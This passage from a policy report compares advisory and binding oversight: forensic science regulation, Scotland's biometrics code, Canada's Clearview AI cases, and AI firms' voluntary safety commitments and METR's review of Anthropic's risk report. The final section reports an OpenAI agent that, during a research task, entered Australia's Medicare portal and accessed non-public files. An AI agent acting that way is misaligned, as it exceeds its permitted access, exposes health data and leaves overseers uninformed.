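Porter had written in 2020 that he did not seek enforcement powers. Webster, the current Commissioner, took the opposite view in his response to the consultation. He wrote that voluntary self-regulation "will not be sufficient to ensure compliance with standards", given how much harm the technologies could do. He also rejected the idea that organisations outside law enforcement should merely have due regard to the new rules, which is the legal duty on which his own office depends.

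Webster proposed a three-level system. For low-risk uses of a technology, an organisation would follow a code and accept audits. For medium-risk uses, it would also have to send the regulator evidence that the technology worked. High-risk uses would need the regulator's approval in advance. Carrying out a regulated activity without meeting the legal conditions would be an offence, as it is for some covert surveillance.

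He wanted a similar range of responses to breaches. The regulator could name an organisation publicly, order it to fix a problem, tell it to stop using a technology and, if necessary, go to court. This range comes close to the enforcement pyramid. Organisations would still audit themselves, but the regulator would check a sample of the results and penalise anyone who refused to take part. That would deal with the main weaknesses of the Commissioner's surveys, in which forces and councils assessed themselves and many did not reply. Inspectors could also visit a force to check who was on a watchlist, who had approved it and whether officers had deleted images on time.

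Approval in advance could be slow and expensive. To reduce the work, Webster suggested that the regulator approve types of technology rather than each system. This would make approval less informative, since the same software can be fair at one match threshold and biased at another. He would therefore also have the regulator monitor thresholds and error rates after approval.

### Police, industry and campaigners

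The three police figures quoted in the Home Office's announcement all welcomed the plan. Al Murray, the director of PoliceAI, the national centre for AI in policing, said that a clearer framework would help forces adopt the technology consistently. Neil Basu and Dal Babu, two former senior officers, also supported legal safeguards or oversight. None of the three commented on the injunction. Because the department chose whom to quote, the options assessment may be a better guide to what serving officers want. In it, officials recorded that legal worries were holding back police use. A chief constable might accept a regulator that could stop a deployment in return for more certainty that everything else was lawful.

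The technology industry also had an interest in certainty. Sue Daley of techUK, a trade association for technology companies, told the Home Office that techUK's members supported "clear, consistent regulation", which she considered crucial for lasting public support. She did not say in her statement whether suppliers should have to open their software to the new body. The question could be contentious, because the manufacturer in the Bridges case had refused to disclose its training data.

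Campaigners wanted more control over when police can use the technology. In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, Liberty, which had supported Bridges, called for independent authorisation and a regulator with real independence and adequate resources. Independent authorisation would catch problems before a deployment, whereas an injunction would usually come after some harm. Authorisation would also push the body's cost towards the upper end of the government's range.

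Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) describes how facial recognition spread through police forces and private companies without any specific law, and calls the need for a framework especially urgent. The group's director, Silkie Carlo, had said that a government serious about consulting would stop police from using facial recognition until the consultation was over, but the government funded more facial recognition vans. In June 2026, several digital rights groups wrote jointly to the Home Office to set out the minimum human rights protections they thought the new law needed, according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026).

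The legal reform charity JUSTICE (2026) focused on the law's scope. It argued that the framework should depend on what a tool does, such as identifying or profiling people, rather than on a list of technologies. It also argued that the framework should apply to every public body engaged in law enforcement, including councils and the tax and benefits departments. Even a strong regulator has no power over an organisation or tool that the law leaves out, as Porter had found with hospitals.

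Other regulators broadly supported reform but wanted to protect their own remits. The ICO welcomed greater clarity in its *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) and insisted that data protection law "must remain central". It also wanted statutory duties of consultation with the new body, without which a police force might get approval from one regulator and an enforcement notice from the other. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Home Office consultation 2025 new legal framework for biometrics and forensics* supported merging the two English offices and recommended Scotland's system, in which people can complain directly to the Commissioner.

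### What remains undecided

In his statement of 17 November 2026, Webster welcomed the government's plans but found them short of detail. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner asked:

- which safeguards would go into the Act and which into the code;
- how the law would measure necessity and proportionality;
- who would decide whether a particular use of a technology worked and was acceptable;
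- what "meaningful oversight" would involve in practice;
- how national technical and operational standards would emerge;
- how anyone would enforce the rules in the commercial sector;
- whether the new body would have appropriate resources.

The first question affects most of the others. Under the present Act, ministers can revise the code without a vote unless either House objects. If Parliament writes the power to demand records into the new Act, a later government will need another Act to remove it. If the details of inspection go into the code, ministers could weaken them much more easily.

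The question about businesses is the hardest to answer from what the Home Office has announced. There are 43 territorial police forces, but thousands of shops could use facial recognition, and an overseer with a budget of a few million pounds could inspect very few of those shops. The ICO already has powers over these companies, so ministers may leave much of the enforcement to the ICO.

The Police Reform Bill, which is meant to contain the answers, was not yet before Parliament when Webster made his statement. Eight days later, MPs on the Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology. The committee's *New inquiry* (2026) asks what governance would keep police use of it proportionate and maintain public confidence. Written evidence is due by 3 February 2027.

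## Regulators with and without binding powers compared

The planned oversight body would absorb the Forensic Science Regulator, who sets standards for forensic work in England and Wales. For its first 14 years that office, much like the Commissioner, had no power to enforce its standards. Parliament then gave it binding powers, so forensic science offers a before-and-after test of the change ministers now plan for facial recognition.

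Two more comparisons come from Scotland, where the police must follow the biometrics commissioner's code, and Canada, where four privacy commissioners with unequal powers investigated the same facial recognition company. In every comparison, the cases differed in more than the overseer's powers.

### Forensic science under an advisory code

The government created the post of Forensic Science Regulator in 2007. Within four years a House of Commons committee wanted the regulator to have statutory powers, and further calls followed over the next decade, according to the regulator's *FSR Newsletter 37* (2021). Ministers agreed in principle long before they acted. The House of Lords Library's *Forensic Science Regulator Bill* describes a government consultation in 2013 and a backbencher's bill in 2018, which ministers planned to support but which made no progress. In the *FSR Annual Report 2019*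 (2020), Gillian Tully, then the regulator, was still expressing disappointment at the delay.

The regulator's code required stronger evidence than the Commissioner's self-assessment tool. A laboratory or police unit had to obtain accreditation, for which assessors from the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) checked its methods, records and staff competence. The regulator set a deadline for each kind of work, but could not penalise anyone who missed it.

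Many police forces missed the October 2017 deadline for accreditation in digital forensics, which includes recovering data from phones and computers. By then UKAS had granted 12 organisations only 17 accreditations for parts of this work, according to Police Professional's *Forensic regulator calls for statutory powers as ongoing cuts 'threaten' criminal justice*.

Some small private firms had decided not to seek accreditation. Tully's *Annual Report* (2018) attributes this to money and to her lack of statutory backing. The choice made commercial sense because police were still buying digital forensics from unaccredited suppliers, and legal aid fees for forensic work had fallen to between 38 and 73 per cent of their level before October 2011, without allowing for inflation. A firm that paid for accreditation had to compete with cheaper firms that hadn't. Ayres and Braithwaite expected sanctions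 to solve this problem.

The advisory code had some effect. Tully (2019) recorded in *Annual Report* that the number of organisations accredited to it rose from 19 to 37 in about a year. But she could not tell how many organisations were not accredited, because nobody knew who was doing forensic work.

MPs later heard that Tully believed she could raise average compliance to 75 per cent under the advisory system, and that only enforcement powers would achieve the rest (Parallel Parliament's *Forensic Science Regulator and Biometrics Strategy Bill Debate* (2020)). Tully wanted those powers, but her estimate still implies that persuasion could achieve most of the compliance.

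### Fingerprints before and after a legal duty

Police fingerprint bureaux, which compare marks from crime scenes with the prints of known people, provide the best evidence of what a legal duty adds. In 2011 judges in a criminal appeal criticised fingerprint work, partly because examiners did not make notes as they worked, and called for common standards. In 2014 the regulator gave bureaux until October 2018 to gain accreditation, and later paid for workshops to help them prepare. In 2017 some bureaux still did not accept the need for notes.

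About nine months before the deadline, every bureau told the senior officer overseeing the work that its status was "green". Only the East Midlands unit, Dyfed-Powys Police and the National Crime Agency met the deadline. The bureaux's own reports had hidden this almost complete failure, which was discovered because the regulator's code, unlike the Commissioner's, relied on an outside assessor.

Meanwhile, the government was writing a 2009 EU decision into British law, which would require fingerprint bureaux to be accredited from 25 March 2019. Police forensic leaders realised this during 2018 and began a coordinated effort, and Tully expected about 80 per cent of bureaux to reach the standard by the deadline. Some would probably have qualified a few months late anyway, but she described the new forecast as substantially ahead of projections made before the regulations went to Parliament.

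This comparison is better than most because the bureaux, the standard and the regulator were the same before and after the law changed. Tully concluded that some organisations would comply only when the law made them. She also gave some credit to national technical and scientific support, so the law was not the only cause. Scotland's fingerprint service had already gained accreditation in 2016, after a public inquiry recommended it, which suggests that a scandal can sometimes have the same effect as a law.

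The new law did not give Tully any enforcement powers. Most bureaux acted because they would soon have a duty to comply, before anybody had tried to enforce it. That is encouraging for the government's plan to make police "abide by" a facial recognition code, even if the new body seldom goes to court. But three forces (Devon and Cornwall, City of London, and Gloucestershire) had not even applied for accreditation by the time of Tully's report. She could only write to their chief officers asking for an assurance that they would send the work to an accredited force.

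Police also put their limited staff and money into fingerprint work, which the law covered, so growth in compliance slowed markedly in digital forensics. The 80 per cent figure therefore overstates what the law achieved for forensic science as a whole. Something similar could happen with cameras if the new body enforces strict rules on facial recognition while the rules for other systems remain advisory.

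By the end of Tully's term, fewer than a third of crime scene investigators met the standard for even straightforward work, according to The Justice Gap's *Forensic science quality on a 'knife-edge'*. In her final report, Tully noted that no provider of image comparison held the correct accreditation. She also found that some forces kept their digital media investigators separate from their digital forensics colleagues, presumably to avoid adopting the standards, The Justice Gap reported.

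### What the 2021 Act added

The *Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021* lets the regulator act against anyone whose forensic work creates a "substantial risk" of harming an investigation or a court case. The regulator can demand documents and other information, and can serve a compliance notice that sets out what the organisation must do and by when. Under the Act's section on *Compliance notices*, a notice can also ban the organisation from a type of forensic work until it has taken a particular step. The organisation can appeal, but if it ignores the notice, the regulator can ask a court for an injunction.

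A breach of the code does not by itself justify a notice, although the regulator may take it into account. Gary Pugh, the regulator from 2021 to July 2025, defended this arrangement in the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025). The largest quality failure he dealt with involved a company that tested blood samples from drivers suspected of taking drugs. The failure led to the reversal of 1,700 prosecutions, yet the company had apparently complied with the code and held full accreditation, so a regulator who looked only for breaches would have had no grounds to step in.

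The Forensic Science Regulator gained the power to investigate in July 2022. Its code became binding in October 2023, and it gained the power to issue compliance notices the same day. According to the regulator, the code kept the basic model of the first advisory version of 2011. Parliament therefore changed the code's legal force much more than its approach, which makes it easier to compare the regulator's work with and without binding powers.

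The binding code also requires practitioners to state in every report meant for court whether they complied with it, according to the Forensic Science Regulator's *Declarations of compliance and non-compliance with the code of practice*. A defence lawyer who reads that a laboratory did not comply can ask the judge to exclude its evidence. Pugh told the Lords that there had been relatively few such challenges so far, partly because of the backlog of criminal cases. Facial recognition has no close equivalent, since a match is usually a lead for officers rather than evidence at trial.

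### Compliance since the code became binding

When Pugh took the job, he asked which organisations he regulated and found there was no list. He surveyed those he could find in 2022 and again in June 2023, shortly before the code became binding. His successor's office repeated the survey in August 2025.

The survey results in the Forensic Science Regulator's *Annual Report* (2026) do not show a general improvement in compliance. In 2023, 22 of 34 types of forensic work had an estimated compliance rate of at least 75 per cent, compared with 19 of 33 in 2025. The office sorted the types into five bands, and between the two surveys 12 types moved up at least one band, nine moved down and 12 did not move. The changes in some of the weaker areas were large.

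| Type of work | Compliance in 2023 | Compliance in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Examining human biological material | 35% | 99.6% |
| Recovering CCTV footage | 22% | 59% |
| Recovering data from digital devices | 19% | 33% |
| Specialist video work | 2% | 19% |
| Crime scene examination | 43% | 40% |
| Technical audio work | 9% | 2% |

A change in how the office counted explains part of the difference between the 2023 and 2025 results. In 2023 it judged each type of work by a single part, so an organisation that failed on that part failed on the whole, whereas in 2025 it looked at all the parts. The office also warned that the 99.6 per cent may leave out some relevant work, because it could not assess every part of the activity.

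Some compliance figures fell because the information behind them improved. Digital forensics units told Pugh that other people in their own forces were ignoring the code. He then asked the senior person responsible in each force to account for everyone doing such work, and the overall compliance figure fell because it now included units that had been missing. Some staff offered him information on condition that he did not tell another unit in the same force. In handwriting analysis, compliance dropped from above 90 per cent to 63 per cent after one police force discovered that it was doing such work and that the work did not comply.

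Tully was never able to establish how many organisations lacked accreditation. Tony Porter had a similar problem as Surveillance Camera Commissioner, when police forces left out their partnerships with private camera operators. An overseer who finds more hidden work will report lower compliance, at least for a while. Ministers could easily mistake this for failure if they judge the new facial recognition body by its figures from the first few years.

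Matt Gantley, the chief executive of UKAS, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that the number of accredited forensic organisations had risen from 71 in 2020 to 92 in 2025, while the share of them complying with the code had gone from 68 to 67 per cent. The number of compliant organisations therefore rose from about 48 to about 62.

Tully's last 25 per cent had clearly not been achieved two years after the code became binding. It may only be delayed, since accreditation can take several years and many organisations started slowly. The advisory deadline for digital forensics passed in 2017, but the Forensic Science Regulator found that many organisations did not actively step up their efforts until the requirement became statutory in 2023. Fingerprint comparison, which has been under a legal duty since 2019, was above 90 per cent by 2025.

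It would be wrong to attribute all 14 of the additional compliant organisations, or every fall in scores, to the Act's powers. In early 2020 the government had committed about £28 million over a year to improving police forensic science, and accreditation had already begun to grow under the advisory code.

The 2025 survey also had a surprisingly poor response. Of the 136 organisations on the regulator's new survey system, 80 (59 per cent) replied, although some answered for several police forces. In 2022 the Commissioner, who had no power to compel replies, heard from 83 per cent of the police bodies he surveyed. The regulator's power to demand information is for investigating suspected risks, and does not obviously extend to a routine survey. If Parliament wants the new body to get complete answers, it will have to make replying a legal duty.

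### Five demands for information and no compliance notices

By July 2025 the regulator had issued no compliance notices. In the previous 12 months he had served five formal demands for information on four parties. Two simply gave an organisation a legal way to share sensitive case files, and the other three came after informal requests had failed.

The regulator's handling of speed estimates shows how much he could do without issuing a notice. Collision investigators sometimes estimate a car's speed from CCTV footage. In October 2023 he learned of unsatisfactory results in tests organisations took in this skill. He wrote to those doing the work about the risks, and 15 police organisations stopped immediately. He also told them to review their old cases.

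The inquiry grew to cover 48 police and commercial organisations. The regulator sorted them into those that had stopped, those that had shown they were managing the risks, and those that had not reassured him and might face enforcement. Where necessary, he used his power to demand information. In August 2024 he also published a warning to the courts, which he told the Lords was poorly received by some.

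This is close to how the enforcement pyramid is supposed to work. But it is weak evidence that holding sanctions in reserve helps, because nobody knows how many of the 15 would have stopped after the same letter from a regulator without powers. A careful chief constable would not want to rely on unsound evidence in any case. Other forces and private companies then took over many of the cases, and Marc Bailey, who succeeded Pugh, found that the quality of the private companies' work varied.

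Another example is the collection of CCTV footage, a basic skill. The police had written their own framework for it, but the regulator's survey found that many forces did not understand it. Pugh and the senior officer in charge then told forces that the framework was now part of a binding code and that Pugh's enforcement powers applied. By July 2025 almost 115,000 police personnel had completed the basic course. The regulator again issued no notices, and the training was cheap and already available.

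The regulator's figures give no sign that binding powers stop people admitting mistakes, as some fear they will. Organisations and individuals referred 115 problems to the office in the year to July 2023, 139 the next year and 183 the year after. In the last of those years, 77 per cent of referrals came from the organisation where the problem occurred. Bailey told the Lords that organisations had also begun to report near misses. But the code obliges organisations to report serious problems, and the regulator had yet to punish anyone, so these figures do not show how candid people would be if penalties became common.

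The office struggled to keep up with referrals. Of the 183 referrals, 149 were still open at the end of the year, and older cases brought the number of open cases to 245. In 2024–25 the regulator had nine staff and a budget of about £945,000, roughly three times what Porter had in 2018/19. Bailey later got about 20 per cent more money and a team of 14, which he said allowed him to carry out a focused inspection. He considered his powers adequate, but wanted formal powers of inspection and penalties that rise with the size of the organisation, so that a large company could not ignore them.

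A regulator may find even strong powers hard to use against an organisation that the system cannot do without. A Lords committee found in February 2026 that one company, Eurofins, provides over 80 per cent of external forensic services. It warned that the regulator might be unwilling to impose sanctions on a near-monopoly, as Scottish Legal News' *England* reported. If many police forces came to depend on a single supplier of facial recognition software, the new body could face the same difficulty.

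### What the binding code cost

Gantley put the annual fees for accreditation at about £6,000 for the smallest organisations and £20,000 for a typical one. An organisation also has to pay staff to test its methods and keep the records that assessors want to see.

The Lords committee had heard that some practitioners left forensic science because they could not afford to meet the requirements on the fees they earned. Another inquiry had called the accreditation process "over-engineered" and arduous. Bailey replied that many of the complaints were anecdotal and that he had started to look for better evidence. Pugh argued that anyone who wanted to do forensic science should find the money to do it properly.

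The Forensic Science Regulator has left the review of forensic evidence for the defence outside the binding requirements. This work can reveal miscarriages of justice, but the people who do it are mostly sole traders and very small businesses, and the regulator thought that regulating it now could make it unviable.

Some of the cost came from badly designed rules. Under the first binding code, assessors inspected each of the 149 sites used by crime scene investigators, even where a force followed the same procedures at all its sites. The second version requires one accreditation for each department. The regulator estimated that this and other changes to the crime scene rules would save the police about £1 million a year.

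The binding code was about as quick to change as the advisory Surveillance Camera Code, although supporters of soft law would expect a binding code to be slow to correct such mistakes. The regulator began consulting on the second version in February 2024, and it came into force 20 months later, in October 2025. Ministers took 17 months to revise the Surveillance Camera Code after the Bridges ruling. The binding code may have kept a similar pace because the regulator drafted it and had a legal duty to keep it under review.

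The regulator can also suspend a requirement without rewriting the code. The code's second version dropped the accreditation requirement for crime scene work until April 2027, because accreditation on the old basis no longer showed that an organisation complied. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Regulator's Notification* (2026) then changed the requirements again. This flexibility is useful, but organisations have less reason to hurry if they expect the deadline to move.

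### Scotland's binding code

Scotland gave its biometrics commissioner binding powers from the start. Under the *Scottish Biometrics Commissioner Act 2020*, the police must "comply with" the commissioner's code of practice, rather than merely have regard to it. If the commissioner considers that they have not complied, he can issue a compliance notice setting out what they must do. Unlike the Forensic Science Regulator, he does not have to show a substantial risk first.

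The code applies to Police Scotland, the Scottish Police Authority (which oversees the force) and the Police Investigations and Review Commissioner (who investigates incidents involving the police). If one of them ignores a compliance notice without a reasonable excuse, the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner may report it to the Court of Session, Scotland's highest civil court, according to the Commissioner's *What we do*. The Scottish Parliament's *Scottish Biometrics Commissioner Bill* (2020) also contained a power to gather information and a procedure for complaints about breaches, neither of which the Commissioner in England and Wales has.

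In his first annual assessment of Police Scotland, the commissioner, Brian Plastow, found that the force had followed the Act and the code. UKAuthority's *Police Scotland wins approval on use of biometrics* reports that nobody had complained about inappropriate use of biometric data in the year since the Scottish Parliament approved the code. The commissioner can issue a compliance notice only if there has been a breach, so he had no grounds to issue one on these findings.

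He had used his power to gather information, though. In April 2023 he served Police Scotland with a formal notice requiring it to show that its new cloud system for sharing digital evidence complied with data protection law.

Police Scotland's clean record cannot fairly be compared with the English forces' much weaker answers on facial recognition, because too much else was different. Plastow deals with one national police force, while the Commissioner deals with 43 territorial forces and hundreds of councils. The Scottish Parliament nominates its commissioner, so he does not depend on the minister responsible for the police. His code covers biometric data such as fingerprints, DNA and images of faces, but leaves out most of the ordinary CCTV that takes up much of the English code.

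Police Scotland had not adopted live facial recognition when Plastow made his assessment, whereas several English forces had. His powers had therefore not been tested in the kind of dispute the English body is likely to face, with a force that wants to expand a contested technology quickly. The police had also identified some areas for improvement themselves, which suggests cooperation, but it is unclear how much an outsider would have found.

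Because Scotland has a single national force, Plastow can assess all of the country's police every year, which was never feasible for the Commissioner's small office in England and Wales. Binding powers are more useful to a regulator who assesses everyone they oversee often enough to know when to use them.

### Clearview AI and four Canadian commissioners

The Canadian case comes closest to a comparison in which only the regulators' powers differ. Clearview AI, an American company, had collected more than three billion photographs from websites and social media without asking the people in them. It sold police forces a tool that could search the collection for a face. In February 2020 the federal Privacy Commissioner of Canada and the commissioners of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta opened a joint investigation.

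Four Canadian privacy commissioners, one federal and three provincial, investigated the same conduct by Clearview and published the same findings in February 2021. They concluded that the company had broken Canadian privacy laws, and recommended that it stop offering its service in Canada, stop collecting images of people there and delete those it already had. The provincial commissioners could issue binding orders, but the federal commissioner could only make recommendations and then ask the Federal Court to consider the matter afresh.

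Clearview had withdrawn from the Canadian market in July 2020, seven months before the report. The investigation may have prompted the withdrawal, but three of the four investigators could issue orders, so it can't be attributed to advice alone. The company disputed the findings and did not agree to delete its photographs of Canadians. By leaving, it had accepted the one recommendation that was easy to follow, since it had few Canadian customers. To delete the photographs, it would have had to find the Canadians in a worldwide collection.

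In December 2021 the three provincial commissioners turned the recommendations into orders. Clearview challenged the orders in court in British Columbia and Alberta, arguing that provincial law did not apply to an American company and that it could not tell which photographs showed people from a particular province.

The Supreme Court of British Columbia rejected Clearview's case in December 2024, three years after the order. In May 2025 a judge in Alberta also held that the province's privacy law applied to Clearview, and upheld the commissioner's finding that the company had no reasonable purpose for collecting the images. But he agreed with Clearview that part of the law restricted freedom of expression too much, because it required consent for too many uses of information that people had published openly online.

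Unlike the recommendations, the orders forced the company to defend itself in court and produced rulings that other foreign companies will have to take into account. They did not get the photographs deleted quickly. An order is harder to enforce against a company with no offices or staff in the country. A British regulator would not have this problem with a police force, but might well have it with the force's software supplier.

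The Royal Canadian Mounted Police had been a Clearview customer. It at first told the federal commissioner, wrongly, that it did not use the tool. In June 2021 the commissioner found that the force had broken the law that governs federal bodies, but again he could only recommend changes. The force disputed his view that it had to check whether suppliers had collected their data lawfully, but agreed to follow his recommendations, which included better checks on new technologies.

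Canada's federal privacy commissioner, who could not issue orders, got a promise of reform from the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, a public body, and a refusal from Clearview AI, a private company. The advice had more influence on the police, who had to answer to ministers, Parliament and the public and needed to stay on good terms with the people they affected. Clearview had already left Canada, and its main customers were elsewhere.

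Canadian ministers introduced bills in 2020 and 2022 that would have let the federal commissioner issue binding orders to companies, but both lapsed before Parliament passed them.

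## How AI developers have kept voluntary codes

A parish council must consider the Surveillance Camera Code and have reasons for departing from it. Most codes for AI developers impose no such duty. They consist of voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law requires a developer to make. Legislatures have begun to turn some of these promises into law, but developers made the most closely studied ones in 2023 and 2024, when breaking them carried no penalty in itself.

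### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to have people try to provoke dangerous behaviour from their models, to protect the models from theft, and to publish what the models could and couldn't do. The companies said they would keep these promises until regulations on the same issues came into force.

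Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how well all 16 companies had kept their commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, taken word for word from the White House text, and searched for anything the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point only if its own documents showed that it had done what the item required. Leaks and news reports didn't count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and item. They agreed on 363 (76 per cent) and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

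The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. Scores varied even more between items than between companies.

| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its model can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
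| Report which uses are inappropriate | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with government | 2 |
| Test for every type of risk on the White House list | 2 |
| Empower its trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

This is roughly what the deterrence model predicts. Every company described what its model could do, which it would have done anyway to sell the model. All 16 got the point for joining a forum because they belonged to the same government consortium. Far fewer could show they had taken steps that would cost money, slow a release or give outsiders awkward information.

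Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run a copy of the model without the developer's safeguards. The average score was 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero. (Wang and colleagues also give a figure of 22.9 per cent, but the individual scores average 17.) The score for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was also low, at 34 per cent. This is odd, because such rewards only work if people know about them, so a company that offered one had every reason to publicise it.

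The highest average score, 92 per cent, was for marking AI-generated pictures and sound so that people can identify them. Half of the companies made no models that generate pictures or sound, and mostly got the points automatically. The eight that made such models still averaged 84 per cent.

### What public documents can verify

A company that published nothing about a commitment may still have kept it. Only one of the eight commitments was to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it protects its model weights. If everything the companies published was true, the average company had kept at least 53 per cent of its commitments and might have kept all of them. The council surveys on camera systems left a similar gap because nobody could check what had not been disclosed.

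The published evidence may also overstate how well companies have kept their commitments. Wang and colleagues gave a company credit for a constructive step even when its other actions undercut that step. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms makes child sexual exploitation harder to detect. Companies that described their security controls got the points for them whether or not the controls would prevent theft.

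Vague wording made matters worse. The companies had committed "generally" to advancing privacy, which almost any company would do in some way. The July 2023 text also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company could have kept releasing models as good as GPT-4, the leading model of the time, without the promises applying. When the second group signed in September, the White House changed the test to whether a model was more powerful than the company's own best.

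The scores also can't show whether the promises changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the next eight averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already matched the commitments better. If so, the opposite happened in the chemical industry, where dirtier firms were more likely to join Responsible Care. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety, averaged 74 per cent and the other ten companies averaged 41 per cent, but the six include some of the world's largest technology companies, which can afford to hire people to write the documents.

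According to Wang and colleagues, MIT Technology Review contacted the first seven signatories a year after they signed, and six replied. The magazine found evidence of progress on testing and watermarks but less on sharing information, and the later scores showed a similar pattern. Neither the magazine's inquiry nor the scoring could replace an inspection. Readers can verify from public documents that a safety policy, a bug bounty or a test report exists, but someone has to see the company's systems and internal records to find out whether an employee could steal the model weights or whether a safety team has ever delayed a launch.

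### The safety policies promised in Seoul

The next set of promises was easier to check. In May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety policy explaining how it would test its models for severe risks and what it would do if it found them. Four more companies joined later. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the evaluation non-profit METR, 12 of the 20 had published a policy.

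The deadline was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Publishing a policy is about the least demanding promise a company can make, since the company writes the policy itself and anyone can check whether it exists. A compliance rate of 60 per cent is therefore poor. Police forces answered the Commissioner's surveys at a much higher rate, although they had to do little more than fill in a form.

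The Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded the policies on a public tracker and concluded that companies had fallen short. But it credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with specifically addressing the risks that worry safety experts most, such as help with biological weapons and models that deceive the people testing them, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*. The companies that took part properly would probably have written a policy anyway, since several had begun publishing them in 2023, before they were asked to in Seoul.

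A written policy at least gives outsiders a standard to hold a company to. Whether they can apply it depends on how much the company lets them see. The best evidence on this comes from Anthropic.

### Anthropic's August report and METR's review

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a threshold in its safety policy for the speed of its own research. According to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in her own name, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects its models' overall abilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained pace they reached before AI contributed much to the work, and AI is a plausible cause (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). The worry is that models that help build their successors may improve faster than anyone can check them.

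In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report, in which it disclosed that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code going into its products and that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). Anthropic also gave METR a private version of the report.

Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version. According to a consultant's commentary, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

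The public wording fairly described Anthropic's best guess, but it left out that the company thought it might already have crossed the threshold, which is the main thing a reader would want to know about an early warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

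METR reached its conclusions after eleven weeks of unusual access to Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. As Brinsa recounts, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal measurements from training and time with researchers, but could refuse individual requests. Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This judgement applied only to well-specified tasks. AP (2026) omitted that qualification when it reported that the company was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

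The estimate was rough. METR's main analysis of test scores gave a speed-up of 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The team would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. A regulator with a legal right to see all the company's files might also have struggled to tell whether the speed-up was above or below two, though it could have required the company to publish its doubts.

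Readers had to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers" (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)). METR could report where the redactions mattered, but not what they covered. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, he accepted that the redactions would make METR's conclusions hard for outsiders to verify, but said that the missing details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up.

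That argument is stronger than it may sound. If the danger is that AI development is going too quickly, publishing instructions for speeding it up would be counterproductive. But the argument supports showing the evidence to someone who can keep a secret, such as a government inspector, rather than letting the company decide what anyone sees.

In the week that METR published, Anthropic told investors in a draft prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it filed an amendment stating that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall progress rather than what it had observed from current ones (Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier it had said in the documentation for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points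 out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about where the research is heading.

METR's review, the prospectus, or both may have prompted the change. In the United States, investors can sue a company over misleading statements in a prospectus, so the company's lawyers had good reason to be careful. Outsiders can't tell which mattered more.

This is close to the best case for voluntary oversight. In February 2026, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic still invited METR back and gave it more access. The terms also improved between reviews. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of a smaller review of the August report's section on misalignment (models pursuing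 aims their developers don't want), though it made no redactions (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). For the November reviews, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything.

But Anthropic chose the threshold, the evaluator and the redactions, and it could withdraw access next year. A company with more to hide does not have to invite an evaluator. Short and Toffel found the same limit among American factories, where promises to self-police meant most at sites that already behaved well.

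### The Medicare breach

A government that depends on a company to report failures that only the company may know about can learn of them months late, as Australia did with OpenAI. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) was working on a health research task when it got into the Medicare Statistics Portal, which belongs to Australia's public health insurance scheme (Health Tech World, *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal*, 2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. The government did not learn of this until September.

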